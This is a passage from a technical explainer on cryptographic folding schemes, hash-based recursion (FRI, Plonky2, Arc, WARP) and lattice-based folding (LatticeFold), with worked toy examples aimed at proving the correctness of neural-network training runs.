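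In the example, the average number of constraints per step falls from six billion to 1.004 billion. The prover still makes two commitments at each step, but their size depends only on the function that ran. The recursion overhead is about the same as Nova's, plus the work of computing φ. Hashing the list takes longer as the number of functions grows, though a Merkle tree keeps the increase logarithmic. The final proof has to cover all the accumulators.

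SuperNova allows φ to depend on private input from the prover. A training proof should not use this freedom, since a developer could then secretly choose which steps to replace. If φ reads only the step count, the schedule is fixed in advance.

### Fewer and cheaper commitments

An R1CS constraint can contain only one multiplication. *HyperNova* (Kothapalli and Setty) uses a more flexible format, the customizable constraint system (CCS), in which one constraint can sum several products of up to d factors each. For instance, a circuit can check that m equals one of four values by requiring (m − a)(m − b)(m − c)(m − e) = 0, which takes one CCS constraint of degree 4 but three R1CS constraints. A sum of four products, as in a small matrix multiplication, takes one constraint instead of four, and the witness no longer has to contain the separate products. Saving constraints on sums of products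 is probably more useful here, because matrix multiplication makes up most of a training step.

Nova's method is inefficient for high-degree constraints, because the number of cross-terms grows with the degree and the prover must commit to each one. Kothapalli and Setty give the example of MinRoot, where one round can be written as a single degree-5 constraint or as three R1CS constraints. Sangria, which adapts Nova to high-degree constraints, needs five scalar multiplications per round and Nova needs six, so the degree-5 format saves only one.

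HyperNova gets rid of the cross-terms by using sumcheck:

1. The prover restates "every constraint of the new step holds" as a claim that a certain polynomial sums to zero. Random weights prevent errors in different constraints from cancelling.
2. The prover and verifier run sumcheck on this claim, which reduces it to a claim about one random point.
3. What remains is a few claims that particular weighted sums of the entries of Z have particular values. The circuit and the random point determine the weights.

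Folding preserves weighted sums but not products. In the one-weight model of the previous section, the sum w + 2x is 7 in step 1 and 82 in step 2. With r = 5, the folded values w = 15 and x = 7 give 29, which equals 7 + 5·82 modulo 97. There is no extra term to correct for, so HyperNova needs neither T nor an error vector. But both statements must use the same weights, and the accumulator's weights come from an earlier random point. HyperNova therefore includes the accumulator's old claims in the new sumcheck, so that both sets of claims end at the same point.

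The prover now commits only once per step, to the witness. The recursion needs one scalar multiplication instead of Nova's two. It also needs a number of hashes proportional to d times the logarithm of the number of constraints, which is about 30 for a billion constraints.

For training, dropping the cross-term could save much more than half the commitment work. Weights and activations in fixed-point arithmetic are short numbers, often of 16 bits or so, which are faster to commit to. According to the essay *Folding Schemes*, Nova's software commits to about a million 16-bit numbers in 35 milliseconds and the same number of 64-bit numbers in 99 milliseconds. A library without this optimization took 370 milliseconds for the 16-bit numbers. The optimization doesn't speed up commitments to Nova's cross-term, because the cross-term mixes the new witness with the accumulator, whose entries are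 random-looking, full-length numbers.

### Activation functions, rounding and memory

Protostar, designed by Bünz and Chen, folds table lookups, which circuits need for functions such as exponentials, together with ordinary constraints. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the step looks up 2, 3 and 2. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs. The verifier then picks a random X, and the prover shows that

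1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 2) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3).

The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry in use. If the prover had looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of X. For an activation function, each table entry combines an input and its output into one number.

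This test needs a random challenge partway through the step, after the prover has committed to the lookups. Protostar allows this because it folds the verifier's checks from a short interactive protocol, including any challenges. Kothapalli and Setty estimate that its prover does about as much work as HyperNova's. Protostar's recursion takes three scalar multiplications to HyperNova's one, but its number of hashes depends only on d. *Protogalaxy* (Eagen and Gabizon, 2024) attributes the extra multiplications to how Protostar combines its checks into one sum, weighted by powers of a random number. The prover has to commit to those powers, and the circuit has to fold the commitments.

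HyperNova can use the same lookup method. The method's main drawback is that its fractions are full-length field elements even when the looked-up values are short. Kothapalli and Setty's *NeutronNova* describes an alternative based on products, which can avoid committing to these full-length elements.

A related technique, offline memory checking, could help with the training state, which Nova's circuit would have to hash twice at every step. The prover keeps the state in a memory outside the circuit and logs every read and write. A random test on the logs then shows that each read returned the value last written. Kothapalli and Setty estimate that Merkle trees, the usual way to check memory, are up to a thousand times less efficient. However, an optimizer step changes nearly every number in the state, so a billion-weight model would still need billions of log entries per step.

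### Many statements at once

In large training runs, different chips process different parts of a batch and then add up their gradients. Each chip runs the same circuit with the same weights, so one optimizer step can produce hundreds of statements of the same form. Folding them one by one means running the folding verifier hundreds of times inside a circuit. Protostar could in principle fold k statements together, but the degree of its polynomials would grow exponentially with k.

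ProtoGalaxy, by Eagen and Gabizon, avoids this growth by assigning the accumulator and the k new statements to k + 1 fixed points and constructing a polynomial curve that passes through the corresponding witness at each point. The folded witness is the curve's value at a random point. Along the curve, the combined error in the constraints is a polynomial in one variable, which must equal the accumulator's known error at one fixed point and zero at the others. Before learning the random point, the prover sends the part of this polynomial that these values don't determine. The error polynomial's degree is about k times d. The number of field operations and hashes in the circuit grows in proportion to this degree plus the logarithm of the number of constraints. The circuit also needs k scalar multiplications to combine the commitments, but doing them together can take much less work than doing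 them separately.

NeutronNova folds two statements with a single round of sumcheck. It introduces a new variable b, which is 0 for one statement and 1 for the other, and runs sumcheck over b alone. The verifier then picks a random r, which leaves one claim of the original size about the witness (1 − r)·W₁ + r·W₂. Each doubling of the number of statements adds one round, so folding 1,024 parts of a batch takes ten rounds. Kothapalli and Setty estimate that the prover does about half as much sumcheck work as in HyperNova. The prover's work also grows in proportion to the number of statements, while in ProtoGalaxy it grows somewhat faster.

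The table shows the work needed to fold one new step into an accumulator, where d is the degree of the constraints and m is their number.

| Scheme | Long vectors to commit to | Scalar multiplications in the circuit | Hashes in the circuit grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | 2 | 2 | neither |
| HyperNova | 1 | 1 | d·log m |
| Protostar | 1 | 3 | d |
| ProtoGalaxy | 1 | 1 | d + log m |
| NeutronNova | 1 | 3 | d |

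For training, the commitments matter far more than the recursion, because even Nova's 10,000 extra constraints are only 0.001% of a billion-constraint step. The design of the step circuit can matter more than either. Kothapalli and Setty cite Nexus, a system that folds the cycles of a simulated processor. Its prover is over a thousand times slower than that of Jolt, a similar system that doesn't fold, largely because Nexus uses 15,000 constraints per cycle. Jolt can only prove programs short enough to fit in memory, though. A developer who compiled a training step into processor instructions and folded those would probably add much more proving time than any of these schemes could save.

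### Less work on the second curve

Nova uses two curves, each with a complete folding verifier, and the verifier on the second curve takes about 10,000 constraints. CycleFold, which Kothapalli and Setty present as part of HyperNova, moves almost all of this work to the main circuit. The second curve handles only scalar multiplications, using a circuit of about 1,000 constraints for each. The main circuit then folds the statements that these small circuits produce. HyperNova needs one such circuit per step, and Nova would need two.

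The saving per step is trivial for training, but CycleFold also reduces the work of producing the final proof. To get a certificate that is quick to check, the prover may want to verify the second curve's accumulator inside a circuit on the first curve. Kothapalli and Setty estimate that this would take over 70 million constraints with Nova's arrangement and less than a tenth of that with CycleFold. They also prove this two-curve version secure.

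HyperNova has another way to keep the weights private. Before revealing the accumulator, the prover folds in a random statement with a valid witness, which masks the real values. The prover must also show that it did this fold correctly, without revealing the random witness. The final SNARK then does not have to hide anything, so it can be simpler and faster to verify.

### Chains and trees

When the prover folds along a chain, the circuit for step 501 takes as input the accumulator for steps 1 to 500, so the prover can't finish step 501 before step 500, however many machines are available. At ten minutes per step, which is within the range Nova's measured speeds imply for a billion constraints, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost two years to prove.

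Folding along a tree lets many machines work at once. The developer divides the run into stretches and saves the training state at each boundary. Each machine starts from a saved state, repeats its stretch of training and folds the steps into its own accumulator. Neighbouring stretches then merge in pairs, as in Valiant's binary tree. A circuit checks that the first stretch's final state digest matches the second's starting digest, and folds both accumulators into one. Each merge takes the same amount of work whether the accumulators represent two steps or 50,000.

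With 1,000 machines, each would fold 100 steps in about 17 hours. Ten rounds of merging would then complete the proof, bringing the total to under 19 hours if a merge takes no longer than folding a step. The 999 merges would add about 1% to the total work. The saved states of a billion-weight model would take up 24 terabytes. Merging in a tree also shortens the path that an extractor must follow back to the start.

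Proof-carrying data is the general version of this, in which each computation can take in results from several earlier ones. Nova's circuit does not support it directly, because it folds one new statement into one accumulator, whereas a merge involves two accumulators and two statements not yet folded into them. HyperNova's sumcheck can take any number of each, and Kothapalli and Setty credit Zhou and colleagues with extending it to proof-carrying data. ProtoGalaxy also has a version for several accumulators. *Folding Schemes* lists folding along a chain as a common mistake that slows folding-based systems.

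The machines also have to send each other their accumulators, including the witnesses. Kadianakis, Zapico and colleagues point out in *KZH-Fold* that in earlier schemes with a small folding verifier, the accumulators grow in proportion to the circuit, which makes those schemes unsuitable for distributed use. A witness with a billion entries of 32 bytes is 32 gigabytes. A fast data-centre network can move that in seconds, but sending it between organizations would be a burden. KZH-Fold makes the accumulator much smaller than the circuit, and its folding verifier needs only three scalar multiplications.

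### Folding proofs of inference

Mira, by Beal and Fisch, folds finished proofs that a verifier checks with pairings. These proofs are very small, but earlier folding schemes could combine them only by writing out the pairings as constraints, which takes a lot of computation. A pairing behaves like a multiplication of two curve points, so adding two proofs produces cross-terms much like Nova's. Mira extends Protostar's method to absorb them. Its prover is 5.8 times faster than the best earlier system for aggregating proofs and uses 9.7 times less memory.

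*ZKTorch* (2025) applies folding to neural networks. Its compiler breaks a model into basic blocks, such as matrix products and lookups, and makes a proof for each. It then folds together the proofs for blocks of the same type, using a parallel version of Mira. The system supports 61 kinds of layer and generates proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system for neural networks.

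The machine-learning work on both Mira and ZKTorch is about inference. Like inference, a backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so much of the method could apply to training. But a training proof would also have to cover the gradients and the optimizer update, and link each step's state to the next.

### The shared commitment

Eagen and Gabizon observed in early 2024 that all the folding schemes then known relied on homomorphic commitments. The schemes above build theirs from elliptic curves, so the prover has to work in a field of about 256 bits. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* gives this field size as the main reason the elliptic-curve version of Jolt was slower than its lattice-based replacement, which uses a 128-bit field. Committing to a 16-bit weight takes little computation before any folding, but the first fold multiplies the weight by a random number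 and turns it into a 256-bit number. Nguyen and Setty (2026), in *Neo and SuperNeo*, use lattices to fold over smaller fields and to resist quantum computers.

In any of the elliptic-curve schemes, including Nova, anyone who could compute discrete logarithms on the curve could forge a proof of a training run.

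## How do hash-based systems chain proofs without elliptic curves?

Hash-based proof systems commit to the prover's values with Merkle trees, so their security depends on a hash function rather than on discrete logarithms. A quantum computer could in principle find hash collisions somewhat faster than an ordinary one, but a longer hash makes up for that. Plonky2 and its successors chain such proofs by recursive verification. Arc and WARP imitate folding instead, which takes extra work because Merkle tree digests can't be usefully added together as Nova's can.

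### From a computation to a polynomial

A hash-based prover first writes the computation as a table, called a trace, in which each column records one value over time. For a training step, the columns might hold weights, activations and the running sums of matrix products. As a small example, take a trace with one column and four rows, 6, 2, 4 and 16, where each number after the first is the square of the one before it, modulo 17.

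The prover assigns a point to each row, here 1, 4, 16 and 13, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes the column's values at those points:

f(x) = 7 + 6x + 15x² + 12x³.

Each point is 4 times the previous one, so moving down a row multiplies x by 4, and the rule becomes f(4x) = f(x)² at x = 1, 4 and 16. The difference f(4x) − f(x)² is then zero at those three points, so (x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16) divides it exactly. If the rule failed in any row, the division would leave a remainder. The prover therefore only has to show that the quotient is a polynomial of low degree, and one quotient would also be enough for a column with a billion rows.

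The prover then evaluates f at more points than the column has rows:

| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 11 |

This longer list is a Reed–Solomon codeword. Its rate is 1/2, because four values have become eight. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so any two codewords differ in at least five of the eight places, even if the original columns differ in only one row. The prover hashes the list into a Merkle tree and sends the root. The evaluation points here include the rows' own points, which a real system should avoid. Opening a value at one of those points would reveal part of the trace, so RISC Zero's *stark by hand*, a longer worked example, keeps the two sets of points separate.

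### Halving the list

The verifier must then check whether the list that the root commits to comes from a low-degree polynomial, without reading the whole list. *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, 2017) introduced FRI, a test that does this by repeatedly halving the list, much as a fast Fourier transform does.

Each halving separates the even powers of x from the odd ones. Here f(x) = (7 + 15x²) + x·(6 + 12x²). The verifier sends a random number, say 5, and the prover writes y for x² and combines the two parts into (7 + 15y) + 5·(6 + 12y) = 3 + 7y. The degree drops from 3 to 1, and the list becomes half as long because x and −x have the same square (for example, 2 and 15, since −2 is 15 modulo 17). With a second random number, 3, the prover turns 3 + 7y into the constant 3 + 3·7 = 7.

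| List | Values |
|---|---|
| Start, in pairs x and −x | (6, 4), (5, 10), (2, 16), (2, 11) |
| After one halving | 10, 14, 13, 9 |
| After two halvings | 7, 7 |

The prover commits to each list before learning the next random number. The verifier then picks a few places at random and checks that each list follows from the one before. The first list has 5 at x = 2 and 10 at x = 15. Modulo 17, half their sum is 16, the value of the even part, and their difference divided by 2x is 3, the value of the odd part. The random number is 5, so the next list should contain 16 + 5·3 = 31, which is 14 modulo 17, and it does.

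If the prover changes the 10 to 11, honest halving gives 9 instead of 14, and the last list becomes 7, 9, which is not constant. But a dishonest prover could write 14 anyway, and only a check on the pair containing the 11, one of four pairs, would catch it. FRI can't rule out a few wrong values. It shows only that the list is close to a codeword, meaning that the two agree in most places. That is enough for a proof because a list with one or two wrong values out of eight is close to only one codeword, so the verifier can treat the root as a commitment to that codeword's polynomial.

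A list of a million values needs about 20 halvings. Earlier tests of this type lost a constant factor of security in each round, so they could run only a few rounds, while FRI loses almost nothing per round (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues 2018, conference version). The number of spot checks depends on the rate. A lower rate means longer lists, and a false list is then wrong in a larger share of places, so fewer checks are enough, but the prover has more values to compute and hash. Many systems choose the number of checks using conjectures about FRI that are now in dispute.

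The verifier also needs values of f at particular points to test the rules there. To show that f(2) = 5, the prover runs FRI on (f(x) − 5)/(x − 2), which equals 16 + 5x + 12x². If the prover claimed that f(2) = 6, the division would leave a remainder, and the resulting list would not be close to any polynomial of the right degree. Arc relies on the same division to fold safely.

### Plonky2

For recursion, the prover needs a circuit that carries out all these checks. The circuit must hash up Merkle paths, redo the halvings at the chosen places and test the rules at a random point. Chiesa, Ojha and Spooner (2019), in *Fractal*, were the first to build recursion this way, with no trusted setup and plausible security against quantum computers. But recursion in Fractal needed circuits of about two million constraints, and each proof took minutes. Polygon Zero's *Plonky2* (2022) describes a system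 that cut the time per proof to a fraction of a second, mainly through its choice of field and hash.

Plonky2 works modulo the Goldilocks prime, p = 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, so every number fits into one 64-bit processor word. Since 2⁶⁴ equals 2³² − 1 modulo p, and 2⁹⁶ equals −1, the processor can reduce a product with a shift and a few additions and subtractions. Elliptic curves need numbers of about 256 bits to keep discrete logarithms hard, but the security of a Merkle tree doesn't depend on the size of the field. The field only has to contain sets of points that can be halved repeatedly, and Goldilocks has such sets with up to 2³² points.

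A small field makes each random test less reliable. For a trace with 2²¹ rows, one of Plonky2's tests has a probability of about 2⁻⁴³ of passing by luck. Plonky2 therefore runs it three times, which brings the probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. For FRI, it draws random numbers from a larger field, whose elements are pairs of Goldilocks numbers.

The choice of hash matters because about 75% of the recursive circuit consists of Merkle checks. SHA-256 shifts and flips individual bits, so a circuit over a large prime field has to represent each bit separately. This can take tens of thousands of constraints per hash (Ivezic, 2026, *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*). Plonky2 uses Poseidon, a younger and less tested hash that consists entirely of field arithmetic. Poseidon takes 12 field elements, raises some or all of them to the seventh power, mixes them with a fixed matrix, and repeats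 this for 30 rounds. A custom gate in Plonky2 computes an entire Poseidon hash in one row of the trace.

The resulting recursive circuit has 4,096 (2¹²) gates. A circuit of this size can check a proof about another circuit of the same size, so a chain can continue indefinitely without the circuit growing. Comparing 4,096 gates with Fractal's two million constraints exaggerates the improvement, though, because each gate fills a row of 135 values, for a total of about 553,000.

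At a rate of 1/8 and an estimated security level of 100 bits, Plonky2 makes a recursive proof in about 300 milliseconds on a 2021 MacBook Air. The library's documentation, on docs.rs' *Plonky2* page, gives about 170 milliseconds on a MacBook Pro. At a rate of 1/256, Plonky2 can shrink any proof to about 43 kilobytes in 11.6 seconds. The lists are then 32 times as long as at 1/8, and proving takes about 39 times as long.

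### One field, but a whole verifier

Plonky2 needs no cycle of curves because its FRI verifier only computes hashes and does arithmetic on trace values, and with Poseidon both take place in the circuit's own field. Nova's folding verifier adds curve points, whose coordinates belong to a different field from the circuit's numbers, so Nova uses a second circuit. Plonky2 also avoids having to link two circuits, the step where Nova's 2023 flaw arose.

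The circuit still contains a whole verifier, including every Merkle path and halving check of the previous proof. Fenzi (2025), in *Why accumulation schemes*, puts a general post-quantum verifier at about a million constraints, compared with Nova's 10,000. The larger circuit is a limited problem for training, because at 300 milliseconds each, 100,000 recursive checks would take a laptop just over eight hours.

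Making a complete proof at every step takes the prover much more work. A trace with a billion values takes up 8 GB in the Goldilocks field. At a rate of 1/8, its codewords take up 64 GB, which the prover has to compute with Fourier transforms and then hash. Passing the training state along is also slow. Plonky2 hashes a circuit's public values inside the circuit, and each Poseidon gate can take in eight new numbers. A billion-weight model's state has three billion numbers, so hashing it would take 375 million gates, over 90,000 times as many as the recursive circuit has. As in Nova, this has to happen twice per step.

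Recursion has an advantage over folding when many machines share the work, because they pass on only proofs, not large private witnesses. However, it requires a full SNARK at each step. *Proof-Carrying Data via Holography Accumulation* (Paslis, Ràfols and Zacharakis, 2026) proposes a compromise between recursion and folding. Its method accumulates the part of the SNARK verifier's work that depends only on the circuit, not the witness, and checks it once at the end, so the machines still don't have to exchange witnesses.

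### Plonky3 and current systems

The blockchain company Polygon used recursion in its zkEVM, a system that proves batches of Ethereum-style transactions. Polygon's *The Go Fast Machine* (2023) explains that several machines prove different batches at the same time, each batch contains the hash of the previous one, and recursion merges the proofs. The first proof of each batch is a STARK, the trace-based type described above, which is fast to make, while later proofs are optimized for size. A training run could use the same arrangement. But if the last proof in the chain depends on an elliptic curve, as very small proofs often do, a quantum computer could forge it even if the earlier proofs are secure.

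Plonky2's successor, Plonky3, is a toolkit for building custom proof systems. It supports several hashes and fields, including the 31-bit fields BabyBear and Mersenne31, whose elements take half the space of Goldilocks elements. Developers now use hash-based proofs mostly in zkVMs, which prove that a simulated processor ran a program correctly. zkVMs usually split the run into segments, prove each one, and merge the proofs by recursion.

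These systems have become much faster. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation reported that the time to prove an Ethereum block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost by a factor of 45. According to MPost's *Ethereum Foundation Details zkEVM Advances And Roadmap For 2026* (2025), zkVMs could by then prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. The Foundation then shifted its attention to security and set three targets for the end of 2026: 128-bit security that does not depend on conjectures, final proofs under 300 kilobytes, and a formal security argument for how each system chains its proofs.

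Future systems may not need Poseidon. In August 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that it was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer in favour of a standard hash from the SHA or BLAKE families. Nobody had published a practical attack on the recommended versions of Poseidon, and Ivezic attributes the change to faster proof systems. One of these is Flock, which Bünz, Rothblum and Wang released in June 2026. It works in fields built from single bits, where the bit operations in standard hashes take little work to prove. It proves 82,100 BLAKE3 hashes per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max and over 660,000 on ten cores, which is about 14 times faster than Plonky3. Flock could let recursion check Merkle proofs with much less computation, but it is a prototype and can only prove many copies of one fixed circuit.

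### Why Merkle roots do not fold

A verifier can't combine Merkle roots the way Nova's verifier combines commitments. A good hash function doesn't preserve linear relations between its inputs, so the verifier can't compute the root of W₁ + r·W₂ from the roots of W₁ and W₂. The prover can compute the folded witness and send its root, but the verifier then needs evidence that the root commits to W₁ + r·W₂.

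The verifier could open all three trees at a random position and check that the third number equals the first plus r times the second. If a quarter of the folded witness is wrong, about 310 such checks have only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of missing every error. But a cheating prover may need to change only one weight in a billion, and a few hundred checks would almost certainly miss that.

*Accumulation Without Homomorphism* (Bünz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) solves this by folding codewords. The prover encodes each witness before hashing it, and combining two codewords gives the codeword of the combined witnesses. Suppose a second column in the earlier example is 3, 9, 13, 16, which also follows the squaring rule. At x = 2, the first codeword is 5 and the second is 15. With r = 3, the folded codeword must therefore be 5 + 3·15 = 50 at that point, which is 16 modulo 17. To switch to a codeword for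 any other column, the prover would have to change at least five of the eight values, so each spot check would catch the switch with probability at least 5/8.

The constraints work much as they do in ProtoGalaxy, but spot checks replace the arithmetic on commitments. Since the only cryptography is a hash, the prover can use small fields. The method also works with any linear code, including codes that are faster to compute than Reed–Solomon.

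### Errors that add up

Spot checks on codewords can still miss a few wrong values. After one fold this does no harm, because the list is still close to the right codeword. But if each fold can leave undetected errors in a fraction δ of the positions, k folds can leave them in a fraction kδ. A prover can therefore start with a codeword for a false statement and change a few values at each fold until the list becomes a codeword for a true statement, which passes the final check.

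To prevent this, the scheme has to fix a maximum depth in advance and make enough checks at every fold to keep the total error small. If codewords are twice as long as witnesses, the total error has to stay below a quarter. For 128-bit security, this requires about 310 checks per fold at a depth of 1, about 3,500 at a depth of 10, and about 35 million for a chain of 100,000 training steps.

A long run therefore needs a wide, shallow tree instead of a chain. If each merge takes 32 inputs, four levels are enough for just over a million steps. Each spot check then has to open 32 Merkle trees at the same position. The prover can avoid most of this work by putting all 32 codewords into one tree, with the values for each position in the same leaf, so that one path opens them all. But it then has to hold roughly 32², or 1,024, finished accumulators at a time while it waits for the others in their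 groups. For a witness of a billion 64-bit numbers, each codeword takes 16 GB, so the prover would have to store about 16 TB.

Bünz and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the prover uses accumulation, which takes little computation, for a few levels and then makes a recursive SNARK that verifies the result. The errors can't build up past that point, so the total depth doesn't have to be limited in advance. The prover also makes far fewer SNARKs than with recursion alone.

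### How Arc removes the limit

In *ARC* (Bünz, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), the same four researchers remove the depth limit by using the spot checks differently. In the first scheme, the verifier compares the opened values with the new list and then discards them. Arc makes them part of the next claim:

1. The prover commits to a new list f, which should equal f₁ + r·f₂.
2. The verifier picks random positions, opens f₁ and f₂ there, and computes the values that f ought to have.
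3. The prover and verifier divide these values out of f, just as the prover earlier divided f(x) − 5 by x − 2. The next claim to check is that the resulting quotient is close to a low-degree polynomial.

If f₁ is far from every codeword, then f₁ + r·f₂ is too, unless r is one of a few unlucky values. To hide this, the prover would have to send an f close to some codeword u, and u would differ from f₁ + r·f₂ in many places. The random positions almost certainly include one of these places. There, u does not have the required value, so the division leaves a remainder, and the quotient is at least as far from the code as the original limit. The prover can no longer make a false accumulator slightly better at each fold, so the attack on the first scheme fails at any depth.

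Arc also needs fewer checks, because it tolerates lists with more errors. Such a list may be close to several codewords, so the verifier asks for the polynomial's value at one more random point, outside the list, to single out one codeword. If codewords are 16 times as long as witnesses, 64 checks per input give 128-bit security, and 32 are enough under a common conjecture about Reed–Solomon codes.

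With 32 checks and a step of about a million constraints, Arc's folding circuit has roughly 200,000 gates. Fractal's verifier has at least 1.1 million. Arc's circuit is still about 20 times the size of Nova's, but this would hardly affect a training run. For a step with a billion constraints, the Merkle paths would be ten hashes longer, and the folding circuit would be about 0.03% of the total.

### WARP and later schemes

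Arc's division works only with Reed–Solomon codes, and encoding a witness with them takes a Fourier transform, which means about 30 passes over the data for a billion numbers. WARP, which Bünz, Chiesa, Fenzi and Wang published in 2025, works with any linear code, including some that need only a fixed amount of work per number to encode. According to Fenzi, the prover's work grows linearly with the size of the statements, as does the work of checking them directly. WARP also works over any sufficiently large field, or an extension of a smaller one, so a developer could choose a field that suits the training arithmetic. The prover still has to hash the codewords, so the total time would fall by much less than a factor of 30.

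When many chips work on the same batch, the folding circuit must combine a commitment from each of them. *Quasar* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025, last revised March 2026) keeps the number of these combinations constant, regardless of the number of chips. The prover commits to all the witnesses together as a single polynomial, and the verifier checks that polynomial at a partly random point. The circuit must still read each chip's public inputs, but that is ordinary field arithmetic. With suitable commitments, Quasar can also have a linear-time prover and plausible post-quantum security.

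Nguyen and Setty name large verifier circuits as the weakness of hash-based folding. For steps with a billion constraints, it is a more serious drawback that hash-based provers gain little from short numbers. Encoding mixes 16-bit weights into full-length field elements, so the prover hashes as much data as it would if the weights themselves were full-length.

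## How do LatticeFold and its successors fold with lattices?

Lattice-based schemes fold as Nova does, by adding a random multiple of one witness to another, but they commit to the witness with a matrix instead of an elliptic curve. The verifier can add the digests, as with Pedersen commitments, and the prover can work in a small field, as with Merkle trees. But the commitment is binding only for vectors of small numbers, and every fold makes the numbers larger. LatticeFold and its successors differ mainly in how they keep the numbers small and prove that they are small.

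### The Ajtai commitment

To commit to a vector w of whole numbers, the prover multiplies it by a fixed, public, random matrix A and reduces the result modulo q:

c = A·w mod q.

The digest c has one entry for each row of A, however long w is. In a toy version, q is 97 and A has the single row (13, 29, 44, 71). The vector (1, 0, 2, −1) then has the digest 13 + 88 − 71 = 30, and (0, 1, −1, 1) has the digest 56. Their sum, (1, 1, 1, 0), has the digest 86, which is 30 + 56. In general, A(w₁ + r·w₂) = A·w₁ + r·A·w₂, so a verifier can fold two digests without seeing the vectors.

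Anyone can find a long vector with a given digest. The vector (29, −13, 0, 0) has digest 0, because 13·29 − 29·13 = 0, so adding it to the first vector gives another vector with digest 30, (30, −13, 2, −1). Linear algebra makes such vectors easy to find for large matrices too, but it gives no control over their size.

The short integer solution problem (SIS) is to find a non-zero vector with small entries that satisfies A·w = 0 mod q. Anyone who could open a digest to two different short vectors could solve SIS by subtracting one from the other. The difference can have entries twice as large, so *Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) requires SIS to be hard up to a bound of 2B if openings may have entries up to B. In the toy version SIS is easy, since (2, 0, 0, 1) gives 26 + 71 = 97, which is 0 mod 97. A real matrix has many more rows, and the short vector has to satisfy all the equations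 at once.

The solutions of A·w = 0 mod q form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. There is some theoretical evidence that finding short solutions is hard. According to the main theorem, summarized in *Zero-Knowledge Password Policy Check from Lattices* (2018), if q exceeds the bound on w by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the number of rows, then solving SIS for random matrices is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in the hardest lattices of dimension n. The bound matters because SIS gets easier as the permitted vectors get longer, and the commitment eventually stops being binding.

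Most folding schemes use a faster version in which the entries of A and w are polynomials instead of single numbers. Each polynomial has, say, 64 coefficients, and products wrap round by the rule X⁶⁴ = −1. With only four coefficients, the rule would be X⁴ = −1, so (1 + 2X)·X³ = X³ + 2X⁴ = X³ − 2. Such a system is called a ring. One polynomial in A replaces a 64-by-64 block of numbers, so the matrix takes 1/64 of the space and the prover can use fast polynomial multiplication. The corresponding problem is Module-SIS. The extra structure might also help an attacker, and a new quantum algorithm targeting structured lattices appeared in November 2026.

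Chen and Boneh report in *LatticeFold* that the ring version is more than 30 times faster to compute than a Pedersen commitment. Its digests belong to the same ring as the witness, so the folding circuit can add them with its own arithmetic and the prover needs no cycle of curves.

### How folding lengthens the witness

Nova multiplies one witness by a random number, called the challenge, from the whole field. With an Ajtai commitment, which is binding only for small entries, that would fail at the first fold, since a challenge of 50 turns an entry of 1 into 50. The challenge has to be small, but if it were drawn from only −1, 0 and 1, a cheating prover could guess it one time in three. The ring solves this problem because its elements are polynomials, and there are 3⁶⁴, or about 2¹⁰¹, polynomials with 64 coefficients that are each −1, 0 or 1.

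Multiplying the witness by even a small challenge increases its norm, which here means the size of its largest coefficient. Each coefficient of a product of two such polynomials is a signed sum of 64 terms, so the norm can grow by a factor of up to 64, but the signs usually cancel enough to keep the growth nearer to √64, or 8. If each fold multiplies the accumulated vector's norm by 8, a norm of 2 reaches 2⁶⁴ after 21 folds, because 2·8²¹ = 2⁶⁴. A training run has perhaps 100,000 steps, but with a 64-bit modulus the entries wrap round by the 21st fold and the digest no longer binds the prover to anything.

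This growth would eventually make an honest prover's accumulator fail the final check. A separate problem arises in the security proof, when the extractor recovers the original witnesses. As in Nova, the extractor subtracts the folded witnesses for two challenges, r and r′, and divides by r − r′ to find w₂.

The division can turn short vectors into long ones. If an entry of the difference is 4 and r − r′ is 2, the result is 2. But if a dishonest prover makes the entry 1, the result is 1/2, which is 49 modulo 97. The extracted "witness" then has the right digest but proves nothing, because it isn't short.

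Choosing challenges only from 0 and 1 avoids the division, since r − r′ is then 1 or −1, but the subtraction can still double the norm. *Lova* (Pham, Fenzi and colleagues, 2024) shows, in a simplified first version of a lattice folding scheme, that the bound doubles once when the prover folds and again when the extractor reverses the fold. The extractor has to go back through every step of the run, so if the bound doubled at each step, it would exceed a 64-bit modulus within 64 steps. The scheme therefore has to keep the honest prover's vector short and also make the prover prove that each vector is short before folding it.

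### LatticeFold's cycle

LatticeFold first uses sumcheck to turn the constraints of a step into claims about weighted sums, much as HyperNova does. It then shortens, checks and combines the vectors. The toy matrix can illustrate one round, with a limit of 8 on the size of the vectors' entries.

1. The prover splits each vector into digits. In base 2, with signs, (5, −3, 6, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0, 0) + 2·(0, −1, 1, 1) + 4·(1, 0, 1, 0).
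2. The prover commits to each digit vector. The digests are 81, 86 and 57, and the verifier checks that 81 + 2·86 + 4·57 equals the original digest, 93, modulo 97.
3. The prover shows that every digit is −1, 0 or 1. These are the only solutions of x(x − 1)(x + 1) = 0, so sumcheck can test the equation for all the digits at once.
4. The verifier picks small random challenges, and both sides combine the digit vectors. With the challenges 1, −1 and 1, the prover gets (2, 0, 0, −1), and the verifier gets 81 − 86 + 57 = 52, which is the digest of that vector.

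Folding two vectors this way combines six digit vectors, so no entry of the result can exceed 6. That is below the limit of 8, so the next round can begin.

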